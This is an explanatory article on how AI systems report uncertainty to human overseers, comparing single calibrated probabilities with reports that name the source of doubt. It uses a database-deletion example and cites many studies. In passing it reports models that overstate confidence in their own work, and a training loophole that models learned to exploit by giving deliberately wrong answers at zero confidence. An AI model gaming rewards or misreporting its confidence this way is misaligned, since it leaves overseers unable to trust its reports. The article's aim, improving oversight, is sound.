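# Structured and single-number uncertainty reports from AI systems to their overseers

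## What an uncertainty report is and what an overseer does with it

An uncertainty report is the part of an AI system's output that indicates how far to rely on the rest. Its reader is the overseer, the person or team who decides whether to accept, check, question or stop what the system proposes. A single-number report, also called a scalar report, gives one probability for the whole answer, such as "70% sure". A structured report divides the doubt by its source and may also give an overall probability. The choice matters more now that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also work as agents that run commands and change files.

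For example, an agent told to clear out old data might propose deleting a database table, which an engineer must approve or refuse. Approving a right proposal is worth +10 to the company, approving a wrong one is worth −30, and refusing is worth 0. The agent reports that it is 70% sure the deletion is right, but approving is better than refusing, on average, only above 75%. At least four different situations would produce the same 70% report.

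The agent may not know whether another team still uses the table. This is *missing information* because the answer exists but the agent hasn't seen it. The engineer can find out by asking the other team or pulling a log of recent queries.

The agent may instead have been asked to delete "the old orders table" and picked the likelier of two tables that fit the description. This is *input ambiguity*. The answer depends on what the requester meant, so the requester can settle it quickly, while the query log may not help.

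The database may instead be an *out-of-distribution input*, a kind that the agent rarely saw in training. The engineer then has reason to distrust the 70% itself, because any track record behind it comes from other databases. The sensible responses are to test the deletion on a copy or give the job to someone who knows the system.

Finally, the agent may have every relevant fact and still have misread a dependency, concluding that no monthly report draws on the table when one does. This is *reasoning doubt*. A colleague, a second model or the same agent on a fresh run has to trace the dependencies again, because fetching more facts won't resolve the doubt.

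In practice the four mix, but the engineer's best next step depends on which one dominates, and a single number doesn't show this. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, gives the example of a shopping agent that may report low confidence because the shop sells many similar shirts or because the customer never gave a colour or size. The agent needs to ask the customer a question only in the second case.

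### Calibration and the Brier score

A system is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the proposals it gives a 70% chance of being right turn out to be right. Calibration is a property of a record of many proposals, so the outcome of one deletion cannot show whether 70% was the right probability to give.

An experiment by Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), reported in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, produced a record that fails the test. They had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, state a probability for each, and then try to settle them. After they removed conjectures that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained.

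| Stated probability | Conjectures | Solutions expected if calibrated | Solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 22 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 12 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 12 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A calibrated model would have solved about 54 of these conjectures, and this one solved nine. The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence somewhat, since anyone who picks the problems they are most optimistic about will pick ones they have overrated. A mathematician could still have used the forecasts to decide what to try first, because a conjecture the model solved had a higher forecast than one it failed to solve about 71% of the time. But a ranking is not enough for the engineer with the database, who needs to know whether this particular proposal clears 75%.

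An agent can also be perfectly calibrated without its reports being useful. If 70% of its proposals are right and it reports 70% confidence in every one, the reports don't help the engineer tell the good proposals from the bad.

A badly chosen rule for grading forecasts can reward an agent for overstating its confidence. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the agent's reported probability and the outcome, where a right proposal counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. An agent that believes its proposal has a 0.7 chance of being right expects a penalty of 0.42 if it reports 0.7 but only 0.30 if it reports 1, so it does best to claim certainty. Under a *proper scoring rule*, an agent gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes.

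The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 or 0. The score is (*p* − *y*)², and lower is better. The agent's 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the deletion was right and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it was wrong. If the agent believes 0.7 and reports it, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it reports 0.9 instead, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and reporting 0.5 also gives 0.25. In general, an agent that believes *q* and reports *p* has an expected score of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², and the second term is zero only when the agent reports what it believes. The first term, here 0.21, comes from the agent's uncertainty about the outcome. An agent that could separate the proposals that are almost certainly right from those that are very unlikely to be right would have a lower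 expected score, so the Brier score rewards being informative as well as being calibrated.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, graded 15 models this way on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. With four options to choose from, someone who guesses at random and reports 25% each time expects a score of 0.1875. Five of the fifteen models did worse than that. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about level with a human volunteer (0.105) who had internet access and one minute per question. The most accurate model was not the one with the best Brier score.

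### Two kinds of uncertainty or four

Machine learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Epistemic* uncertainty, such as a model's uncertainty about the capital of Mongolia, comes from lack of knowledge, and more information or training could reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty, such as uncertainty about the next toss of a fair coin, comes from randomness or openness in the matter itself, and a better model would not remove it.

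The database case doesn't fit neatly into the categories of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and its ambiguity fits worst. Given only the words "the old orders table" and two tables that match, even the best possible model can only divide its probability between them. With that information alone, the uncertainty looks irreducible and therefore aleatoric, but asking the requester one question would remove it.

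Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) generalize the argument in *Position*. Uncertainty that a model cannot resolve from the conversation so far is aleatoric if the conversation is fixed at that point, but becomes epistemic if the model can ask another question. They adopt Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's conclusion from engineering that the labels reflect which uncertainties the modeller means to reduce, not a boundary in nature. Ordinary questions are often ambiguous in this way. The release date of the first Harry Potter film, for example, depends on the country, and Kirchhof and colleagues cite a count that found ambiguities of this sort in 56% of the test questions in a standard collection of Google queries.

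One can put a number on the ambiguous part. Entropy, written H, measures in bits how widely a probability distribution spreads. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) defines the uncertainty due to ambiguity as the entropy of the answer Y given the request x, minus the entropy that remains once a clarification C has come in:

I[Y; C | x] = H[P(Y | x)] − H[P(Y | x, C)]

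A 70–30 split has an entropy of 0.88 bits. If the uncertainty comes only from the two matching tables, the reply to "which one?" reduces the entropy to zero, so ambiguity accounts for all 0.88 bits. If it comes from a misread dependency, the reply doesn't change the entropy.

The remaining sources also fit poorly into the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Missing information counts as epistemic, but further training would not supply it, because no training set includes the habits of the team next door. Unfamiliar input is epistemic in the textbook sense, but the extra training data cannot arrive before the engineer has to decide, and until then the estimate itself is in doubt. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, imagine a self-driving car that learned on the roads of San Francisco and then meets a Boston winter. Good calibration on dry roads does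 not guarantee good calibration in snow. Reasoning doubt does not fit naturally into either category, because the agent has all the facts, nothing in the database is random, and more thinking would help.

Specialists disagree about what counts as epistemic uncertainty. If a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two hypotheses, that an event is certain or that it is impossible, some theorists would say its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum because the hypotheses disagree completely, while others would say it is close to zero because so few hypotheses remain. Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the terms but want authors to define them and say what they are for. The four sources are a more useful division for an engineer deciding whether to approve a deletion, because each source suggests something the engineer can do.

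### Where the figure comes from

Engineers have four ways of getting a confidence figure out of a language model.

A model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. Combining these *token probabilities* over an answer gives a confidence figure with almost no extra computation. However, many commercial providers withhold the probabilities, which also depend on the answer's wording as well as its truth. If a model could express the same correct answer in twenty ways, each of the twenty may have a low probability.

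*Agreement among samples* estimates confidence from the model's outputs alone. The engineer runs the same request ten times, and if seven runs propose the same deletion, the confidence is 70%. This takes ten runs instead of one, and an agent that works in many steps needs ten at every step. The method also can't detect a mistake the model makes every time, because all the runs agree.

The easiest way to get an uncertainty report is to ask the model for one. *Verbalized confidence* is the confidence a model states in its output. Eliciting it takes a single run and no special access, which is why Matsnev regards prompting as the only practical family of methods for agents built on closed commercial models. The model can also state its confidence in words instead of a number. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected some 50,000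 human ratings of hedging phrases such as "probably" and "I am not entirely sure". They found that most leading models of the time, including GPT-5, hedged unreliably unless carefully prompted.

A researcher with access to a model's internal activations can also train a small classifier (a probe) on them to predict whether an answer will be right. Training the probe requires a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Its prediction may differ from the confidence the model states. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites work by Miao and Ungar, who found that the internal signal that tracks accuracy and the one behind the stated confidence point in unrelated directions.

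Of the four, verbalized confidence extends most directly to a structured report, since a model can write down a reason as easily as a number, though the reason may not be good.

### How models came to state their confidence

Researchers began studying verbalized confidence seriously in 2022. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state a confidence after each answer to an arithmetic problem. The training target was the model's own success rate on that type of problem. The training covered only addition and subtraction, and the skill carried over unevenly to other questions. On questions with several right answers (name a prime number below 208), the stated confidences had a mean Brier score of 0.22, against 0.37 for the token probabilities (lower is better). On multiplication and division, the stated confidences scored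 0.16 and the token probabilities 0.10.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, that the token probabilities of large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. They also trained models to predict, before answering, the probability that they knew the answer, called P(IK) for "I know". The predictions did well on the kinds of question used in training. On new kinds, they still helped separate the questions a model could answer from those it could not, but they were poorly calibrated.

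Developers finish training chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which steers a model towards the answers people prefer and tends to worsen the calibration of its token probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) showed that asking a model to state its confidence recovers some of the lost calibration. For ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, the stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the share of repeated samples that gave the same answer. Calibration error summarises the gap between confidence and accuracy across bands like those in the table above. On trivia questions, GPT-4's error was 0.078 using the share of samples and 0.024 using stated confidence. Asking for several candidate answers before the confidence number also helped. ChatGPT's error on science questions was 0.234 with one guess and 0.065 with four.

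On questions built around popular misconceptions, GPT-4's error with a single guess was still 0.35. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, tested five models on a wider range of tasks, from arithmetic to professional law, and found that they were usually overconfident. In arithmetic, the models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five, but their accuracy was far lower.

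Current models are close to calibrated on some short tasks but badly overconfident on long ones. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence in spotting such portraits differed from its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. The engineer's agent is more like the coding agents that Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested on real software in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. Agents built on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 22% of the time, but when the same model reviewed the finished work, it estimated a 77% chance of success. On command-line tasks, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, measured milder overconfidence of 13 to 15 points for the large open model GLM-5.2, and up to 41 points for a small one. An overseer can seldom look up such figures before buying.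 *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveys the technical reports of major model releases since GPT-4 and finds no calibration measurements in any of them.

Suppose, then, that the engineer could have either the bare 70% or the 70% with a line about where the doubt comes from. Views on which is better divide over three questions:

1. Can anyone tell the sources of a model's uncertainty apart, when one doubt so often feeds another?
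2. Can an overseer trust the model's own account of them?
3. Do people who receive such an account decide better for having it?

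## The case for one calibrated probability

An engineer who can only approve or refuse the deletion needs just one thing from the agent, the probability *p* that the deletion is right. Approving earns 10 with probability *p* and loses 30 with probability 1 − *p*, so its average value is

10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 30

Refusing is worth 0, so approving is better when *p* is above 0.75. At 0.70, approving loses 2 on average, so the engineer should refuse, whatever the source of the doubt. The agent may not know who uses the table, may have guessed which table the requester meant, or may have misread a dependency. Other payoffs only move the threshold. If a right approval gains *G* and a wrong one loses *L*, the engineer should approve when *p* exceeds *L*/(*G* + *L*).

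The argument works only if *p* is the probability given everything the agent knows, which is a stronger requirement than calibration. Suppose the agent's 70% proposals turn out right 80% of the time when the request was ambiguous and 60% of the time when the reasoning was shaky, with equal numbers of each. The agent is calibrated, yet an engineer who knew the source of the doubt would approve the ambiguous cases and refuse the others. A defender of the single number can reply that the agent should have used the source to report 80% and 60%, and then the engineer wouldn't need to see it. The argument also assumes that the engineer can only approve or refuse, so it doesn't cover cases where the engineer can ask a question or run a test first.

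### When the probability itself is uncertain

An agent may be unsure of the probability too. Say it can't tell whether a database is of a kind where 90% of its proposals are right or a kind where only 50% are, and it thinks the two equally likely. Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, would have the agent average them:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

The engineer loses nothing by seeing only the average. Approving is worth +6 on the first kind of database and −10 on the second. These average −2, the same value as for a well-established 70%. The value of approving rises linearly with *p*, so only the average of the possible values of *p* can affect the choice.

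The economist John Maynard Keynes gave a classic reply, first published in 1921 and included in *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes*. He argued that new evidence can raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, but always adds to the *weight* of the argument. A 70% estimate based on a thousand similar deletions has more weight than one based on two. Keynes kept this distinction in later writing. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) quotes his warning against relying on matters that are "very uncertain", by which he did not mean very improbable.

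Karl Popper presented the same point as a paradox. Before anyone tosses an unfamiliar coin, the probability of heads is a half. After a million tosses, half of them heads, it is still a half, so the single number doesn't reflect the added evidence. But weight has proved hard to measure. Keynes thought the weights of two arguments could be compared only in some cases. Almost a century later, Peden (2018), in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, noted that there was still no accepted way to formalise weight, and defended a measure based on how imprecise the probability is. An agent that reported weight would therefore have no agreed scale to use.

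The weight of evidence behind a probability affects how much the next result should change it. If one proposal on the new database turns out right, the agent in the example should raise its probability for the next one from 0.70 to about 0.76, which is above the threshold. A probability of 0.70 based on a thousand cases would hardly change. This difference is a reason to gather more evidence before deciding, but an engineer who can only approve or refuse can't do that.

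Daniel Ellsberg's challenge is more direct because it concerns the choice itself. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, since the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse. Ellsberg says in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) that many reasonable people choose this way deliberately. In highly ambiguous situations, they act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates. An engineer who does this might treat an 80% based on thin evidence as if it were 72%, and refuse, so they would want to know how thin the evidence was.

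A Bayesian would reply that this caution costs money. Approving at a true 80% gains 2 on average, so an engineer who refuses a thousand such proposals gives up about 2,000. If a wrong deletion would be worse than −30, the engineer should change the −30, which raises the threshold whether the evidence is thin or solid. This argument is convincing when the agent's 80% reports have been right 80% of the time. Without that record, "a true 80%" is an assumption, and Ellsberg's cautious chooser looks much more sensible.

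### What an overseer can do with one number

Anyone who later learns whether the deletion was right can score a stated probability and compare two systems by their scores. The Brier score is one way to do this. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) builds another from the engineer's calculation. For an overseer with threshold *t*, a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −*t*/(1 − *t*), and abstaining scores 0. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer scores −3, the same ratio as the engineer's 30 to 10. Since overseers have different thresholds, the final score is an average over all thresholds. A right answer given with confidence *s* then scores *s*, and a wrong one scores *s* + ln(1 − *s*), which is −0.50 at 70% confidence and −3.62 at 99%. As with the Brier score, a model does best by stating its true probability.

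Wu and colleagues compared twelve models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, and found differences that the usual calibration error misses. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same calibration error (68.1% and 68.8%). But Llama scored lower (−2.97, against −1.26 for Mistral) because it gave more of its wrong answers with near-certainty. There is no comparable way to score two paragraphs of explanation against each other.

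An engineer can also correct a single number without changing the model. *Isotonic regression* takes past answers marked right or wrong and fits a never-decreasing curve from stated confidence to actual success rate. When Wu and colleagues tried this for five models on SimpleQA, calibration errors fell from between 61% and 89% to between 1.5% and 6%. The corrected confidences were no longer misleading, but they gave an overseer almost nothing to act on. The models' scores rose from as low as −3.86 to only about 0, which a model can get by never answering.

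When there are more proposals than anyone can check, a reviewer can start with those the AI is least confident about. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models from different families the same 100 trivia questions. In randomly chosen pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had the higher stated confidence about 96% of the time for one model and 94% for the other. These percentages are rough because the models made only nine and eight errors, but a reviewer who checked either model's answers from least to most confident would have found most of the errors early.

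Finally, an organisation can fix its threshold before any proposal arrives, so that the engineer can't make an exception because an explanation is persuasive. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose this for tests of language models. The instructions would state the threshold and a matching penalty for wrong answers, and "I don't know" would earn 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance, so a model always scores best on them by guessing.

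With a hard threshold, a small change in the reported confidence can change the decision. When Meyer and colleagues used equivalent wording to ask the models again for their confidence in the same answers, the new figure fell on the other side of a 0.8 threshold in 4% to 9% of cases.

### Training a model to give the number

Reasoning models usually learn by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a solid solution and a wrong guess costs nothing, so the training encourages confident guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model writes out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its doubts and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is correctness minus the Brier score:

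*R* = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

As before, *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 70% confidence, a right answer earns 0.91 and a wrong one −0.49.

One might worry that the model will find an easy way out by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, stating zero confidence and collecting a perfect Brier score. Damani and colleagues prove that this doesn't pay. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the model does best to state *q* = *p*, which leaves an expected Brier penalty of *p*(1 − *p*). The expected reward is then

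*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²

This grows with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The correctness term is essential because, under the Brier penalty alone, the deliberate error scores 0 while a sincere 70% answer has an expected score of −0.21. With a logarithmic penalty instead, the deliberate error would beat any answer less than about 65% likely to be right, even with the reward for correctness.

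In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) identified which rewards have this loophole and showed that models can learn to exploit it on ordinary datasets. The Brier term is safe only if its weight is no greater than the weight on correctness. RLCR weights the two equally, so it is exactly at this limit.

Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack information it needed. In a separate run, they trained the same model on 15,000 maths problems. Calibration error is measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

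| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on HotpotQA** | | | |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| **Trained on maths** | | | |
| Before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Reward for correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

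On questions like those in training, the model became far better calibrated and lost less than one point of accuracy. RLCR also halved the error in the last column, but the remaining error of 0.21 is enough to turn a true 55% into a reported 76%, which would lead the engineer to approve.

Later experiments found weaknesses in RLCR. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models with RLCR on maths and measured calibration errors of 0.20 to 0.28 on other kinds of question. One of them, a Llama model, scored 52% on maths, compared with 59% when trained with the ordinary reward. Their variant has the model state a second confidence, in its reasoning. If the answer is right, the training penalises a gap between the two confidences, and if it is wrong, it penalises high confidence in the reasoning. This reduced the calibration errors on other kinds of question to between 0.16 and 0.19 and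 recovered much of the lost accuracy. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, found that a model trained with RLCR stated quite different confidences for the same answer when they sampled it several times.

RLCR also has the model write something close to a structured report. The HotpotQA prompt calls for specific weak points in the answer, including ambiguities in the question, but the reward requires only that an analysis be present and scores only the number. Writing the analysis still improves the number. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip it, the error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. On maths, the analyses stayed generic and often mentioned no particular step of the solution, yet the confidences were still much better than before. So a model can learn to give a fairly good probability without learning to explain its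 doubts well.

#### Training on entropy

RLCR learns from outcomes that are either right or wrong, so the result on a single question gives little evidence about whether 60% or 80% was the better estimate. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-stage method that gives the model a more fine-grained target than right or wrong.

They first sample several answers to each question and compute the entropy of their meanings, which is zero when all the answers agree. Entropy isn't a probability, so they use questions with known answers to fit an S-shaped curve that converts it into the chance that the model's answer is wrong (*Platt scaling*). Finally, they show the model a question with its earlier answer and have it write a sentence or two of reflection, then the probability that the answer is wrong. The reward is 1 minus the distance between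 that probability and the curve's estimate, with no extra reward for coming closer than 0.05. Because the target is a probability, the model does best by matching it, whereas a distance penalty would encourage overclaiming if the target were only right or wrong.

Jenane and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on 18,000 trivia and search-engine questions. Calibration error fell from 42% to 7.2% on similar questions, and from 32% to 3.2% on school maths problems, which weren't used in training. A model they trained with a Brier reward had errors of 15.7% and 33.3% respectively, though it was slightly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Because the answers were already fixed, the Brier reward had no term for correctness, so this isn't quite a comparison with RLCR. Once trained, Jenane and colleagues' model needs only one fixed answer and one short reflection, which avoids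 the extra computation of repeated sampling.

The weakness of this approach is that it trains a model to match the agreement among its own samples, even when they are wrong. If a model makes the same mistake in every sample, the entropy is low and the training teaches it to be confident. This is not rare. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, all the extra samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. The method can also fail because of how the training data are filtered. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes an attempt to teach a small model to state how much its samples agree. The planned version failed because its filter had removed the low-confidence examples, leaving the targets with too little variety. A second version without the filter produced a usable signal, but it was closer to yes or no than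 to a graded probability.

#### Training on the threshold

Another option is to give the model the threshold and let it decide whether to answer. An earlier attempt at this failed. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to a detail of the training algorithm. The algorithm compares several answers to the same question and divides their rewards by the spread of those rewards. When the answers receive only two different rewards, which was common, the division cancels the size of the penalty, so a wrong answer is penalized no more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.1. The researchers dropped the division and scaled the rewards down at high thresholds to keep training stable.

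As the target in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions their model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. But a user who asked for 90% accuracy still got only about 81%. An overseer who had seen a probability for each answer could have noticed the shortfall and set a higher threshold, so it seems better to show the probability.

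### A number with nothing behind it

When an expert states a probability, most listeners assume that a well-understood procedure produced it, as with rain forecasts or the odds of surviving an operation. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, gives the example of a financial adviser who puts the chance of a portfolio going bust at 0.05% and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry even if the adviser sincerely believed the figure. The engineer who reads "70%" may likewise mistake a guess for the result of such a procedure. Valentine suggests saying plainly, before giving such a number, that no good model exists, but concedes that people tend to drop this preface when they quote the number.

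Overseers can judge an AI system's probability by the system's track record instead of by the procedure that produced the number. If 280 of the last 400 proposals to which an agent assigned about 70% were right, its next 70% estimate deserves the same trust as a rain forecast. The developer could publish this record once for the whole system, and each report could remain a single number. Valentine's objection still holds against a model that states its confidence without a track record. Overseers often face such models today because developers often release them without publishing calibration measurements.

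### Groups hidden by the average

A well-calibrated agent can still mislead its overseer. Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals, all at 80%, and 80 turn out right, so it is perfectly calibrated. Of the 80 proposals that concern familiar databases, 72 are right, but of the 20 that concern an unfamiliar kind, only 8 are. The engineer approves everything, since 80% is above the threshold, and ends up with +200. Approving only the proposals for familiar databases would have yielded +480.

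Real models show gaps at least this wide. Wu and colleagues measured GPT-4o's calibration error at 3.5% on multiple-choice medical questions and 70.5% on the obscure facts of SimpleQA. The usual corrections, isotonic regression and Platt scaling, don't help much because they apply one curve to every case, as *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (2024) points out. That paper instead uses *multicalibration*, which requires the number to be right within each of many groups as well as overall. The groups may overlap, so a single deletion can belong to the groups for large tables, weekend requests and unfamiliar databases. The method finds a group whose stated probabilities are off, adjusts them, and repeats until no group is off by more than a small margin. In the example, the agent would then report 90% for familiar databases and 40% for the others, and the engineer could earn the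 +480 using only that number.

Somebody has to choose the groups in advance, though, and each group needs enough past outcomes to correct against. The first proposal on a new kind of database has no past outcomes, so the agent's number is at its least reliable, and the engineer cannot tell this from the number.

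## The case for naming the source of the doubt

The calculation that favours a single number assumes that the engineer can only approve or refuse the deletion. Most engineers can also ask the team next door whether it still uses the table, or have a colleague trace the dependencies again. Which of these is worth doing depends on where the doubt comes from.

### What the source is worth to the engineer

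Suppose half of the agent's 70% proposals are doubtful because a fact is missing and half because the reasoning may be wrong. Asking the other team subtracts 1 from the payoff and resolves the doubt only if a fact is missing. An independent recheck subtracts 3 and resolves the doubt only if the reasoning is in question. If the check resolves the doubt, the engineer approves the 70% of proposals that are right, at +10 each, and refuses the rest, for an average payoff of 7 before subtracting the 1 or 3 for the check. If the check doesn't resolve the doubt, the proposal stays at 70%, so the engineer refuses it and loses the 1 or 3.

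| What the engineer does | Missing fact | Reasoning doubt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve at once | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Refuse at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the other team only | 6 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Recheck only | −3 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Do both at the same time | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Run the check that fits the source | 6 | 4 | 5 |

An engineer who has time for one round of review and doesn't know the source of the doubt does best to order both checks together, which yields 3. Knowing the source raises this to 5. The correct probability is 70% in both cases, so the engineer still needs to know which case it is. The earlier defense of the single number, that a good agent would account for the source in its probability, therefore fails here.

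The agent's label for the source may be wrong, of course. Say it is right with probability *q*, whichever source is the true one. An engineer who runs only the check that the label points to earns 5 on average when the label is right and loses 2 when it is wrong (1 for a pointless question, 3 for a pointless recheck). The average is

5*q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 7*q* − 2

This beats 3 only when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Following labels no better than a coin toss would bring the engineer down to 1.5, which is worse than having no labels.

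The engineer can lower that bar by trusting the two labels to different degrees. Skipping the expensive recheck after a "missing fact" label is worthwhile if that label is right more than 4/7 of the time (57%), because 7*q* − 1 is then above 3. A "reasoning doubt" label has to be right more than 6/7 of the time (86%) to justify skipping the cheap question, and below that it is better to run both checks. Fairly unreliable labels can therefore be of some use to an engineer who knows how unreliable they are.

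Labels are worth much less if the engineer can see the result of one check before deciding whether to run the other. Without a label, the best plan is to ask the other team first and order the recheck only if the answer doesn't settle things. Asking always subtracts 1 from the payoff, and the recheck subtracts another 3 half the time, so the expected payoff is 7 − 1 − 1.5 = 4.5. A perfect label adds only 0.5, by avoiding questions that wouldn't have helped. If the label is right with probability *q*, an engineer who starts with the check it names and runs the other if necessary has an expected payoff of 3 + 2*q*, so the label helps only if it is right more than 75% of the time.

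These figures depend on the assumptions that each proposal has exactly one source of doubt, that the two sources are equally common, and that the right check fully resolves the doubt in a way the engineer can recognise. They also depend on the 70% being accurate for both sources and on the label taking no effort to read. The assumption of a single source is probably the weakest, because a proposal with both a missing fact and shaky reasoning needs both checks, and a label that names only one source would mislead the engineer.

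The label can be more valuable with different numbers. If there are four equally common sources, with a separate check costing 2 for each, an engineer who runs the checks in turn needs 2.5 of them on average and earns 2, while one who knows the source needs only one check and earns 5. Labels are also more valuable when checks are slow, since an engineer who has to wait a day for the other team can't easily go through them one by one. If checks cost almost nothing, the engineer can run them all and ignore the labels.

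Decision theorists call the quantity behind this example the *value of information*. It is the expected value of the best decision after an answer comes in, minus the value of the best decision now. Asking the other team is worth 7 when a fact is missing and 0 when the reasoning is in doubt. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, gave language models a rule based on this quantity. The model estimates the value of each question it might ask, asks the best one if its value exceeds the penalty for interrupting the user, and otherwise acts. They tested the rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. In 18 of 20 conditions, it did at least as well as the best alternative method, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives by hand for each task. One alternative kept asking until the model's stated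 confidence passed a threshold. In the guessing games with a low penalty per question, confidence alone was a worse guide to whether to ask, as the database example would suggest. The best confidence threshold scored 11.49, while the value-of-information rule scored 14.14.

### Reports for agents that can hold a conversation

Kirchhof and colleagues make the broader case. They object to dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic because a follow-up question can turn one into the other, and they therefore propose three replacements.

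They call the first *underspecification*, meaning whatever the user has left open. Besides an omitted detail, this can be the task itself. Someone who pastes in a letter and writes "make this better" may want the spelling corrected or the tone softened. If *t* stands for the tasks the user might have in mind, the probability of an output *y* given the request *x* is an average over them:

P(*y* | *x*) = ∫ P(*y* | *t*) P(*t* | *x*) d*t*

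Even when the model is sure what to write for each possible task *t*, it can be unsure which response to give because only the user knows which task is intended.

The second proposal, *interactive learning*, is for the model to ask for the information it lacks. Asking too many questions can drive the user away. The model can also avoid asking, either by writing a long, vague answer that covers every reading of the request or by silently filling the gap with its own assumption. The third proposal, *output uncertainty*, is for the model to explain the doubt that remains. It would describe which answers are still plausible, why it can't choose between them and what would settle the choice, rather than give only a probability. The engineer would learn that two tables match "the old orders table", that the agent picked the one nobody has written to since March, and that the requester can confirm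 the choice.

Such a description is useful only if it reflects the model's own uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues worry that a model might instead list the possibilities that usually appear in similar texts. They suggest grading the list like a prediction interval, by whether it is as short as possible while still covering every likely answer. They also concede that a number is better when the report goes to another program, which can compare a number with a threshold far more easily than it can interpret a paragraph. They expect people to make better decisions with the paragraph, but their support for this is mainly users' own accounts of blindly trusting answers that came with high confidence.

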